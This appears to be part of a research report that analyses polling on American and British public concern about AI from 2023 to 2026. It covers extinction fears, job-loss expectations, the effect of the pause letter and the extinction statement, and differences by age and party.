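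The second poll also gives a reason not to take the level of concern too literally. In it, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, fewer than said they were concerned about AI causing it. More people report concern when a pollster names a particular danger, even though the general question already covers it. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each.

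Concern then fell in each of the next three polls. YouGov found that it was 43% among 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, and YouGov (2024) found that it was 39% among 1,073 adult citizens on 14–18 March 2024. It reached a low of 36% in a YouGov poll of 1,110 citizens between 27 November and 3 December 2024, and YouGov noted the decline since April 2023. YouGov (2025) found almost the same level, 37%, in March 2025.

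The share then rose again, and YouGov reported 43% for 27–30 June 2025. The latest reading before September 2026 was 45%, from a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. In that survey, 18% were very concerned, compared with 19% three years earlier.

Concern fell from 46% to 36%, then recovered to 45%. Both changes are too large to be chance alone, if the usual margin-of-error formulas work for an opt-in panel. The margin is about 4 points for the fall and about 5.5 for the rise. The evidence for the individual steps is weaker. Concern rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, which barely exceeds the margin for two polls of that size. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said in early May 2026 that AI was advancing too fast, and 65% said so three weeks later in response to a similar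 question. Either opinion shifted by 6 points in three weeks, or small differences in wording and sampling can produce a change of that size.

The share who said they were not very or not at all concerned rose from 40% in April 2023 to 49% in March 2025, then fell to 38% in April 2026, so the pattern didn't come from changes in how many people were unsure. Changes in weighting can't explain it either. By the end of 2024, YouGov was weighting its samples to 32% Republicans, up from 28% in its second poll of April 2023. Even if Republicans were 20 points less worried than everyone else, that change would lower total concern by less than a point. The weights also stayed nearly constant during the recovery in 2025 and 2026.

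Expecting AI to cause human extinction is a stronger claim than being concerned about AI, and comparing poll figures across such questions would produce false trends. In early June 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In a YouGov poll at about the same time, 22% agreed that everyone would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, while 50% disagreed. In April 2023, 44% of YouGov respondents had called it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. The difference between that figure and the 27% in 2026 doesn't show that belief fell, because the pollsters, populations and wording all differed.

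A difference in method may also explain why 55% were worried in the Monmouth University poll of January 2023 and only 46% in the first YouGov poll ten weeks later. Almost nobody told Monmouth's telephone interviewers that they didn't know, while 13% of YouGov's online respondents were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, the YouGov figure would be about 53% (46/87).

### How real was the dip of 2024?

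A large probability sample also recorded lower worry in 2024, so the decline in the opt-in panel is hard to blame on the panel itself. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 5,835 adults conducted between 29 April and 6 May 2024. The share who believed AI does more harm than good was 31%, down from 40% a year earlier, a far larger drop than chance would produce in a sample of that size. Most of the shift was to the view that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 56% held in 2024. The share who believed AI does more harm than good was still 31% in 2025.

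The best American evidence of normalization comes from two pollsters with different kinds of panel. They found that after ChatGPT's first year, fewer people regarded AI as harmful on balance or as a threat to humanity. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview in the same period.

Other measures did not dip. The Pew Research Center figure was 51% in August 2024, three months after Gallup's low reading. The share of people expecting job losses was unchanged at 75% in the same Gallup survey in which fewer people called AI harmful. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organization, found that Americans worried more about AI's impact on their lives and society in 2024 and early 2025 than in 2023, with little change between the two later surveys. Its 2025 survey had about 5,600 respondents, weighted to match the population. The 2023 figures came from separate surveys, so differences in how the organization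 found its respondents might explain part of the increase.

The Sentience Institute (2024) asked people from two suppliers of survey respondents, Ipsos and Prolific, the same questions, and some of the answers differed significantly. A researcher who changes suppliers between two surveys may therefore report a change in opinion that did not occur.

Question wording explains more of the disagreement than panel type does. In four of the opt-in polls, respondents chose from a list the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The share who chose "concerned" was 49% in March 2024, 46% in December, 47% in March 2025 and 47% in April 2026, according to YouGov and its earlier reports. "Cautious" stayed at 53% or 54% throughout. In the same four samples, concern about extinction went from 39% to 36%, 37% and 45%. General unease therefore stayed nearly flat while concern about catastrophe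 dipped. The most likely explanation for 2024 is that Americans stayed uneasy about AI while fewer of them thought it would end in disaster or do more harm than good.

The low readings of December 2024 still call for some caution, because several measures were low at once. In that poll, 34% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be negative, down from 42% in March, and 28% of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI, compared with 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. Americans may have been unusually relaxed that week, or the poll may have reached an unusually relaxed group. The fresh sample of March 2025 supports the low figure for extinction concern but not the one for effects on society, which 40% of that sample expected to be negative.

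The rise in concern in 2025 looks larger than it was. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, an increase YouGov called steady. But the share had already been 42% in March 2024, and the 5-point difference between that and the June 2025 figure is within the margin of error.

Extending this series back to 2023 is also risky. YouGov compared the 42% in March 2024 with 35% in June 2023, but in 2023 it had asked what effect AI was having, as one item in a list of technologies, rather than what effect it would have. In December 2024, when people answered both kinds of question, the results differed: 28% thought AI had already had a negative effect, and 34% thought its effects would be negative. If the questions about AI's effect so far are comparable, the share who saw a negative effect fell from 35% in mid-2023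 to 28% at the end of 2024, which again fits a dip.

### The second rise

By 2026, the pollsters who had found worry falling were finding it rising. In a Gallup survey of 3,270 adults on 4–11 May 2026, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up 8 points in a year and almost back to its 2023 level. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, which had risen slowly for two years, fell from 31% to 27%.

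Quinnipiac University found a sharper change between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought so about education rose from 54% to 64%. On daily life, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell from 38% to 34%, so more of the change came from undecided people than from people who had expected more good. Yet the share who said AI affected their lives a lot was 21% in both years.

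The share of adult citizens who wanted AI to be much more regulated also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in March 2025 and 48% in April 2026, according to YouGov.

The series differ on when concern rose, but this may be because the polls were taken at different times. In the opt-in polls, nearly all of the increase came between December 2024 and June 2025, and the figures then levelled off. Concern on Gallup's harm question didn't rise until 2026. If Gallup interviewed people in the spring of 2025, as it did in 2024 and 2026, its low 2025 reading would have come before much of the rise. The interval between Quinnipiac's polls also includes the summer of 2025. A rise concentrated in 2025 would fit all three sets of results.

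The best evidence that the rise in concern then paused comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is not a statistically significant change. Differences between the samples can hardly explain this result, because 1,241 people took part both times. The survey could detect changes of opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same period. Individuals also changed their minds about AI's impact more than the totals suggest. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position.

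The second rise brought concern about harm and extinction back to about its earlier level. The harm figure was 39% in 2026, compared with 40% in 2023, and extinction concern, at 45%, was one point below its first reading. The harm figure isn't high by the standards of earlier decades, since 42% had given a similar answer in 2015 and 39% in 1987, though to other pollsters and about a hypothetical technology. Americans were about as worried as they had been before the dip, although the models were now much stronger. This pattern fits poorly with either a steady slide into indifference or alarm that grows in step with AI's capabilities.

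### Jobs

Expectations of job losses were the exception and rose past their earlier levels. In the Gallup series, 79% of adults in 2026 thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, compared with 75%, 75% and 73% in the previous three years. McClain and Park report that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. The levels differ because the pollsters offered different answer options and time spans, but all three increases were larger than chance would explain.

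Pew asked the same panel both questions in August 2024 and June 2026. The share expecting job losses rose by 7 points, while the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by one. Americans had therefore become more pessimistic about at least one consequence of AI, even though their answers to the broader question barely changed.

Americans were less sure that job losses would affect them personally. Quinnipiac University found that 24% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. In the opt-in polls, concern about losing one's job, hours or pay was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in April 2026, with a low in December 2024. Wording may explain some of the disagreement between the polls, since a worker can fear shorter hours without expecting the job to disappear.

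Answers to one job question in the opt-in polls are too erratic to support any trend. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. These groups contain perhaps 500 or 600 people, too many for chance alone to explain swings this large, and no other series moved the same way.

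In most of the four surveys Gallup (2026) conducted between 2023 and early 2026, only 3% to 4% of workers said it was very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years.

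## How much of the 2023 rise came from the pause letter and the extinction statement?

The pause letter and the extinction statement probably caused only part of the 2023 rise in concern, and no survey shows how much. In the United States, fear of extinction was about as common before the two documents as after. In Britain, the share of people who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled between early 2022 and the weeks around the statement. Experiments show that such warnings can change people's minds for at least a few minutes.

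### What the two documents asked for, and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. The institute's reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The institute also quoted OpenAI's statement from a month earlier that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit their growth, and replied that the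 point had come.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute invited them to sign. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March, and the total number of signatures later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute could verify them. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Elon Musk signed but few people at the leading AI labs did. The institute believed that the labs would also like a pause but felt they had to keep up with their competitors.

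Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a much shorter statement. Its 22 words read in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war and proposes no particular action. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, whereas one sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the details. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks, also signed.

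The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed. No other Meta leaders had signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face. Sceptics told reporters that AI was still too immature to threaten human existence, and that its biased and incorrect answers were a more pressing problem.

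The center's stated aim was to make the subject easier to talk about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble on how difficult people found it to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. A public list of respected names could ease the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky had described. The press noticed the statement, and ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison".

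But the center's press release presented the statement as confirming public concern that was already growing, and cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

### Four events in six months

The two Pew Research Center surveys that recorded the jump in general concern can't separate the effects of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, because all three came between the surveys. GPT-4 and the letter are dated eight days apart. Both came after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and before the extinction statement, which appeared exactly six months after ChatGPT.

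More frequent surveys would have helped only partly, because the causes may have worked together. Suppose someone believed the pause letter only after trying ChatGPT, and would have thought ChatGPT harmless without the letter. Neither event alone would have alarmed that person, so the alarm can't be divided into a percentage caused by each.

Fear of extinction is easier to date than general concern. Monmouth University and YouGov polls show that it was already common in January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement, and was no higher just after the letter or in the November after the statement. Neither document seems to have caused a lasting rise in Americans' fear of extinction, although the polls could have missed a brief spike in June.

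The sense that AI is a threat had also grown before most people could have heard of the extinction statement. Anthis and colleagues found this rise in survey answers they collected in April and May 2023, which helps rule out the statement as the main cause, but not the letter. Their previous survey was in late 2021, so the interval also includes the public controversy in mid-2022 over Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

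British polling comes closest to the extinction statement. YouGov has asked Britons several times to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023, according to YouGov (2023), published about a week after the statement. AI was the only cause whose share had risen since early 2022. The rise is too large to be chance. One of the 2022 polls sampled 1,747 adults (YouGov 2022), and for two samples of that size the margin of error for the change would be about 2 points.

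Answers to this question follow the news closely. In January 2022, 43% of Britons named nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. By mid-2023 the figure for nuclear war had fallen to 55%. A week of headlines about AI and extinction could therefore have produced much of the 10-point rise for AI, and the effect might have faded just as fast.

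The share of Britons who thought human extinction likely in their own lifetime stayed at 9–11%. More people named AI as a possible cause, but it still ranked far behind nuclear war, climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Public support for precautions grew more than fear did, and started growing earlier. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so almost half of the increase came before ChatGPT.

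### How much support did a pause have?

Most Americans backed a pause as soon as pollsters asked about one. In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 41% strongly. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted the letter's warning, but gave no argument against a pause.

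A week later, YouGov tested whether that wording had influenced the answers. It randomly divided 1,000 adult citizens into three groups. One read a bare question about a pause, one read the original wording, and the third read the original wording plus a statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Around the same time, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a question that mentioned technology leaders on both sides. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, asked 300 people whether labs should pause and let them answer "maybe".

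| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read | For a pause (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Leaders' call for a pause | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57 | 22 |
| YouGov, second poll | Leaders' call for a pause | 61 | 19 |
| YouGov, second poll | Leaders' call and critics' reply | 60 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities | Leaders on both sides | 51 | 25 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Question with "maybe" as an option | 24 | 39 |

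YouGov's three groups amount to a small experiment on whether the signatories persuaded anyone. Support was 4 points higher when YouGov mentioned them, but with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 7.5 points, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. Many respondents had presumably heard of the letter already, which would weaken the effect of a reminder.

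The last row suggests that much of the support was tentative. In the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, 24% of respondents said yes and about 37% said "maybe". Together they make up 61%, the same share that supported a pause in YouGov's poll, which didn't offer "maybe" as an answer. Some YouGov respondents who "somewhat" supported a pause might have chosen "maybe" if they could.

Three or four weeks after the pause letter, Americans were willing to slow AI down, but most worried little about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war, and more people expected good from AI than harm (48% to 31%).

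### News and social media around the releases

News coverage of AI grew and became darker, mostly before the extinction statement. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label the type of situation, such as a warning, described in each of about 49,000 sentences that mentioned AI. Coverage rose tenfold, though the search engine they used may favour recent articles. AI also became more closely associated with danger, and experts and political leaders became more prominent. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement, so the statement can explain almost none of these changes, though the pause letter could explain some.

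A study of newspaper headlines from almost the same twelve months gives a less alarming picture. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) analysed 1,682 headlines from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries. They statistically combined nine headline features into an "AI anxiety index" from 0 to 10. The features included whether AI was the one acting, whether the verb used for AI normally describes a human action, whether the headline mentioned a fear such as machines replacing people, and stylistic choices such as questions and personal pronouns.

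The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 in the six months after. The average anxiety score rose by about 11%, but it fell by 7% in national newspapers and rose by 61% in regional ones. Part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in which newspapers were writing about AI. La Voz de Galicia, the Spanish paper with the lowest score of all ten, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards, as other regional papers took up the subject. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

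The timing does not suggest that the pause letter made headlines more anxious. The index began to fall in both groups of newspapers in March 2023, when GPT-4 and the letter appeared, while the number of headlines kept growing until the end of May. But the index measures clickbait style as well as fear, and a sober headline can report a frightening claim. On a simpler measure of tone, the share of negative headlines rose by 59% after ChatGPT's release and the share of positive ones fell by 26%, though positive headlines remained more common.

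News coverage of AI was mixed. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between AI's promise and its danger, at times paradoxically. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a later comparison of six world regions, found that threats to human existence made up at most 9% of news coverage of AI's risks.

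People posted more about AI on social media, but their posts did not become more negative. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) reports a dramatic rise in interest in AI after ChatGPT but no significant change in overall sentiment. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 145,219 posts about ChatGPT on the Chinese platform Weibo and found that attitudes were more positive in the seven weeks after GPT-4 came out than in the months before. Those seven weeks also include the pause letter. Most posts about education were neutral, and the rest were more often negative than positive.

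People who post about a new chatbot are probably keener on it than most people, so these results don't show that the wider public was calm. They do count against the idea that seeing a stronger model is frightening in itself. In the months after ChatGPT's release, danger came up more in the news than among people discussing the product, so warnings could have contributed to the rise.

### Can a warning change someone's mind?

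Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide who reads it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. A control group read nothing. The other participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about threats to human existence, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits.

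In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. These are small changes from a few headlines, and the experiments did not test whether they lasted. The effect may have been larger in 2023, when fewer people had heard the argument.

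Longer items seem to shift opinion more. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people before and after they read or watched one news item about AI's dangers, from outlets including CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time and Fox News. The share who said labs should pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the labs reached 54% after the CNN and CNBC items, but fell after a Fox News item. Only about 50 people saw each item, so the differences between outlets may be due to chance. The survey also had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in one sitting may guess what the researchers hope to see. One commenter pointed out that the survey supplier's users were unusually liberal and educated.

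The audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 heard a much longer warning. Nate Soares of MIRI argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present, those whose two surveys could be matched. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

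That comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and arrived with estimates far above those of most AI researchers. Even so, the changes varied with how much people already knew. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

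If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, warnings should have had their greatest effect in 2023, when the subject was new to most of the public. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. But nobody had asked that question before the statement, so the 70% may include many people who would already have agreed.

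An experiment also ensures that every participant gets the message, which a public letter can't do. If a warning raised concern by 15 points among people who took it in, and a third of the country did, national concern would rise by 5 points, about a third of the rise in general concern that Pew measured. These figures are hypothetical, since no survey recorded how many people took in either document, but the warnings could have mattered in this way without explaining most of the rise.

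### Advertising or distraction?

Some critics saw the warnings as a sales pitch. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, wrote in March 2023 that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy". Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quotes him and reports the writer Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then helped to write them. The newspaper also noted that Musk, after signing the pause letter, was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT. People were still making the marketing charge in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and many called it either a blunder or fear marketing,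 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The accusation that the warnings were marketing fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Company heads could sign the statement without harming their business, whereas the letter would have stopped their most important work for six months, and few people from the labs signed it. A commercial motive also wouldn't explain why Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger. The Future of Life Institute answered the accusation of hype by arguing that many leading scientists thought human-level AI was achievable, that AI companies were openly trying to build it, and that success would have profound consequences. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction drove the boom in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted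 the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

Other critics thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI posed risks today. Organizers of both documents said people didn't have to choose between addressing present and future risks. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns, and pointed to its support for laws against them. The Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already feeling.

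The evidence on individuals favours the organizers, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about existential threats reduced concern about present harms. In their second experiment, people who read such headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

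Lawmakers and funders may behave differently from newspaper readers, because they have limited hearing time, staff and money to divide among problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. The review treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question, and experiments on newspaper readers cannot measure that effect.

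## Which groups and countries grew more worried, and do users of AI worry less?

Since 2023, concern about AI has kept rising among Americans under 30 and has fallen among those aged 50 to 64. Fear of extinction has risen steeply among liberals but not among conservatives. Frequent users expect more good from AI than people who never use it, but they are just as likely to think it will harm jobs and privacy. It isn't clear whether using AI made them more hopeful.

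### Young adults kept getting more worried

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, but it changed a great deal within age groups. McClain and Park give the percentages for each group.

| Age | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
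| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose about equally in every age group, by 13 to 16 points. Over the next three years, it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and by 3 among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 2 among those aged 65 and over.

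The 13-point rise among adults under 30 and the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 nearly cancel out in the national figure. If adults under 30 are about a fifth of all adults, they raised the figure by 2.6 points (0.20 × 13). If people aged 50 to 64 are about a quarter, they lowered it by 3 (0.25 × 12). Neither change is likely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points even if each survey had only 400 people in each group.

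The membership of each age group also changed as people grew older. About two in five of the adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young to take part in 2021. But this turnover can't explain the whole rise in concern among young adults. The adults under 30 in 2021, 31% of whom were more concerned than excited, were roughly 23 to 34 years old in 2026, when concern was above 50% in both of the age groups they belonged to. Turnover explains even less of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. About a fifth of them had been in their late forties in 2023, when the age group they then belonged to was 11 points less concerned than the 50-to-64 group. If nobody had changed their mind, these newcomers would have lowered the figure by only about 2 points.

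People aged 50 to 64 therefore fit the normalization claim best. Their concern rose by 18 points from 2021 to 2023, and two-thirds of that rise had disappeared by 2026, while the models became far stronger. But the share who were more excited than concerned only rose from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of those who became less concerned moved to being equally concerned and excited.

Young adults fit the claim that the public grew more alarmed. In 2023 they were the least concerned age group, 19 points below people aged 65 and over, but by 2026 the gap was 4 points. The share of young adults who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. The national average could therefore stay level while some people got used to AI and others grew more alarmed.

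### Why the young?

Fear for jobs is a plausible reason for the difference between age groups. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% to 73%. It rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, by 3 among those aged 50 to 64 and by 5 among the oldest group. Changes in general concern followed the same ranking. Concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 4 among those aged 30 to 49, was unchanged in the oldest group, and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. A comparison of four groups can't establish a cause, but this match would be expected if worry about work were driving the difference.

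Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* cites a poll in which about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 thought that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because of AI. According to Axios, research indicates that this happens far less often than people think, and employers' reluctance to train young staff, especially with so much remote work, may explain some of the slow hiring of graduates. The belief could raise concern even where it is mistaken.

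Polls differ on whether younger people are more pessimistic about work. In a survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. Six weeks later, McClain and Park's survey found that the youngest group was more likely to expect fewer jobs than the oldest group, of whom 63% did. McClain and Park's result deserves more weight because they used a random sample and can show a trend.

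Young adults' pessimism extends beyond work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. Most young adults use chatbots, but they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

The most worried age group depends on the question. People aged 65 and over had the highest concern in the table, but McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July 2026, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Only 4% of the oldest group are mainly excited about AI, so slight unease is enough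 to make many of them "more concerned than excited".

Young adults were more worried about extinction from the start. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Much of this gap had little to do with AI. Young adults were also about twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction from any cause (62% to 29%), and 30% of them thought extinction was at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group.

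### Republicans calmed down and Democrats did not

When Pew first asked in 2021, and again in 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned. The Democratic share had been 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.

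The national figure therefore stayed level even though worry shifted between the parties as well as between generations. Republicans became less worried after the jump of 2023, when normalization should have set in, while Democrats as a group never became less worried from one of these surveys to the next.

Concern about extinction has divided liberals and conservatives even more sharply. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points, well below the 19-point rise.

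YouGov published the comparison around September 2026, so part of the rise among liberals may be a reaction to that month's warnings. Earlier national totals also suggest that some of the rise was recent. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add almost 5 points to the total, yet the total was one point lower in April 2026 than in April 2023. Either moderates had become less worried by then, or a good part of the liberal rise came after April 2026.

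Other polls from 2026 also found Democrats more worried, by margins that depended on the question:

| Date | View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race | 46 | 37 |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45 | 38 |
| Jun–Jul 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41 | 36 |
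| 18–21 Sep 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 |

The first row comes from YouGov and the next two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The last is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which also reports a share of 45% among independents. The 24-point gap in September is far wider than any in the summer survey, but it doesn't show that the earlier gaps tripled, because the September question counts only the strongest answer and was asked after two weeks of alarming news.

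Less than a year earlier, in October 2025, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans for *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. They rated 16 worries about AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence. Political views did not predict a person's average level of concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet become politicized.

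Republicans' and Democrats' changing opinions of the government may explain part of the divergence. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. President Trump took office in January 2025 and made American dominance in AI a goal. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the country to lead in AI, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

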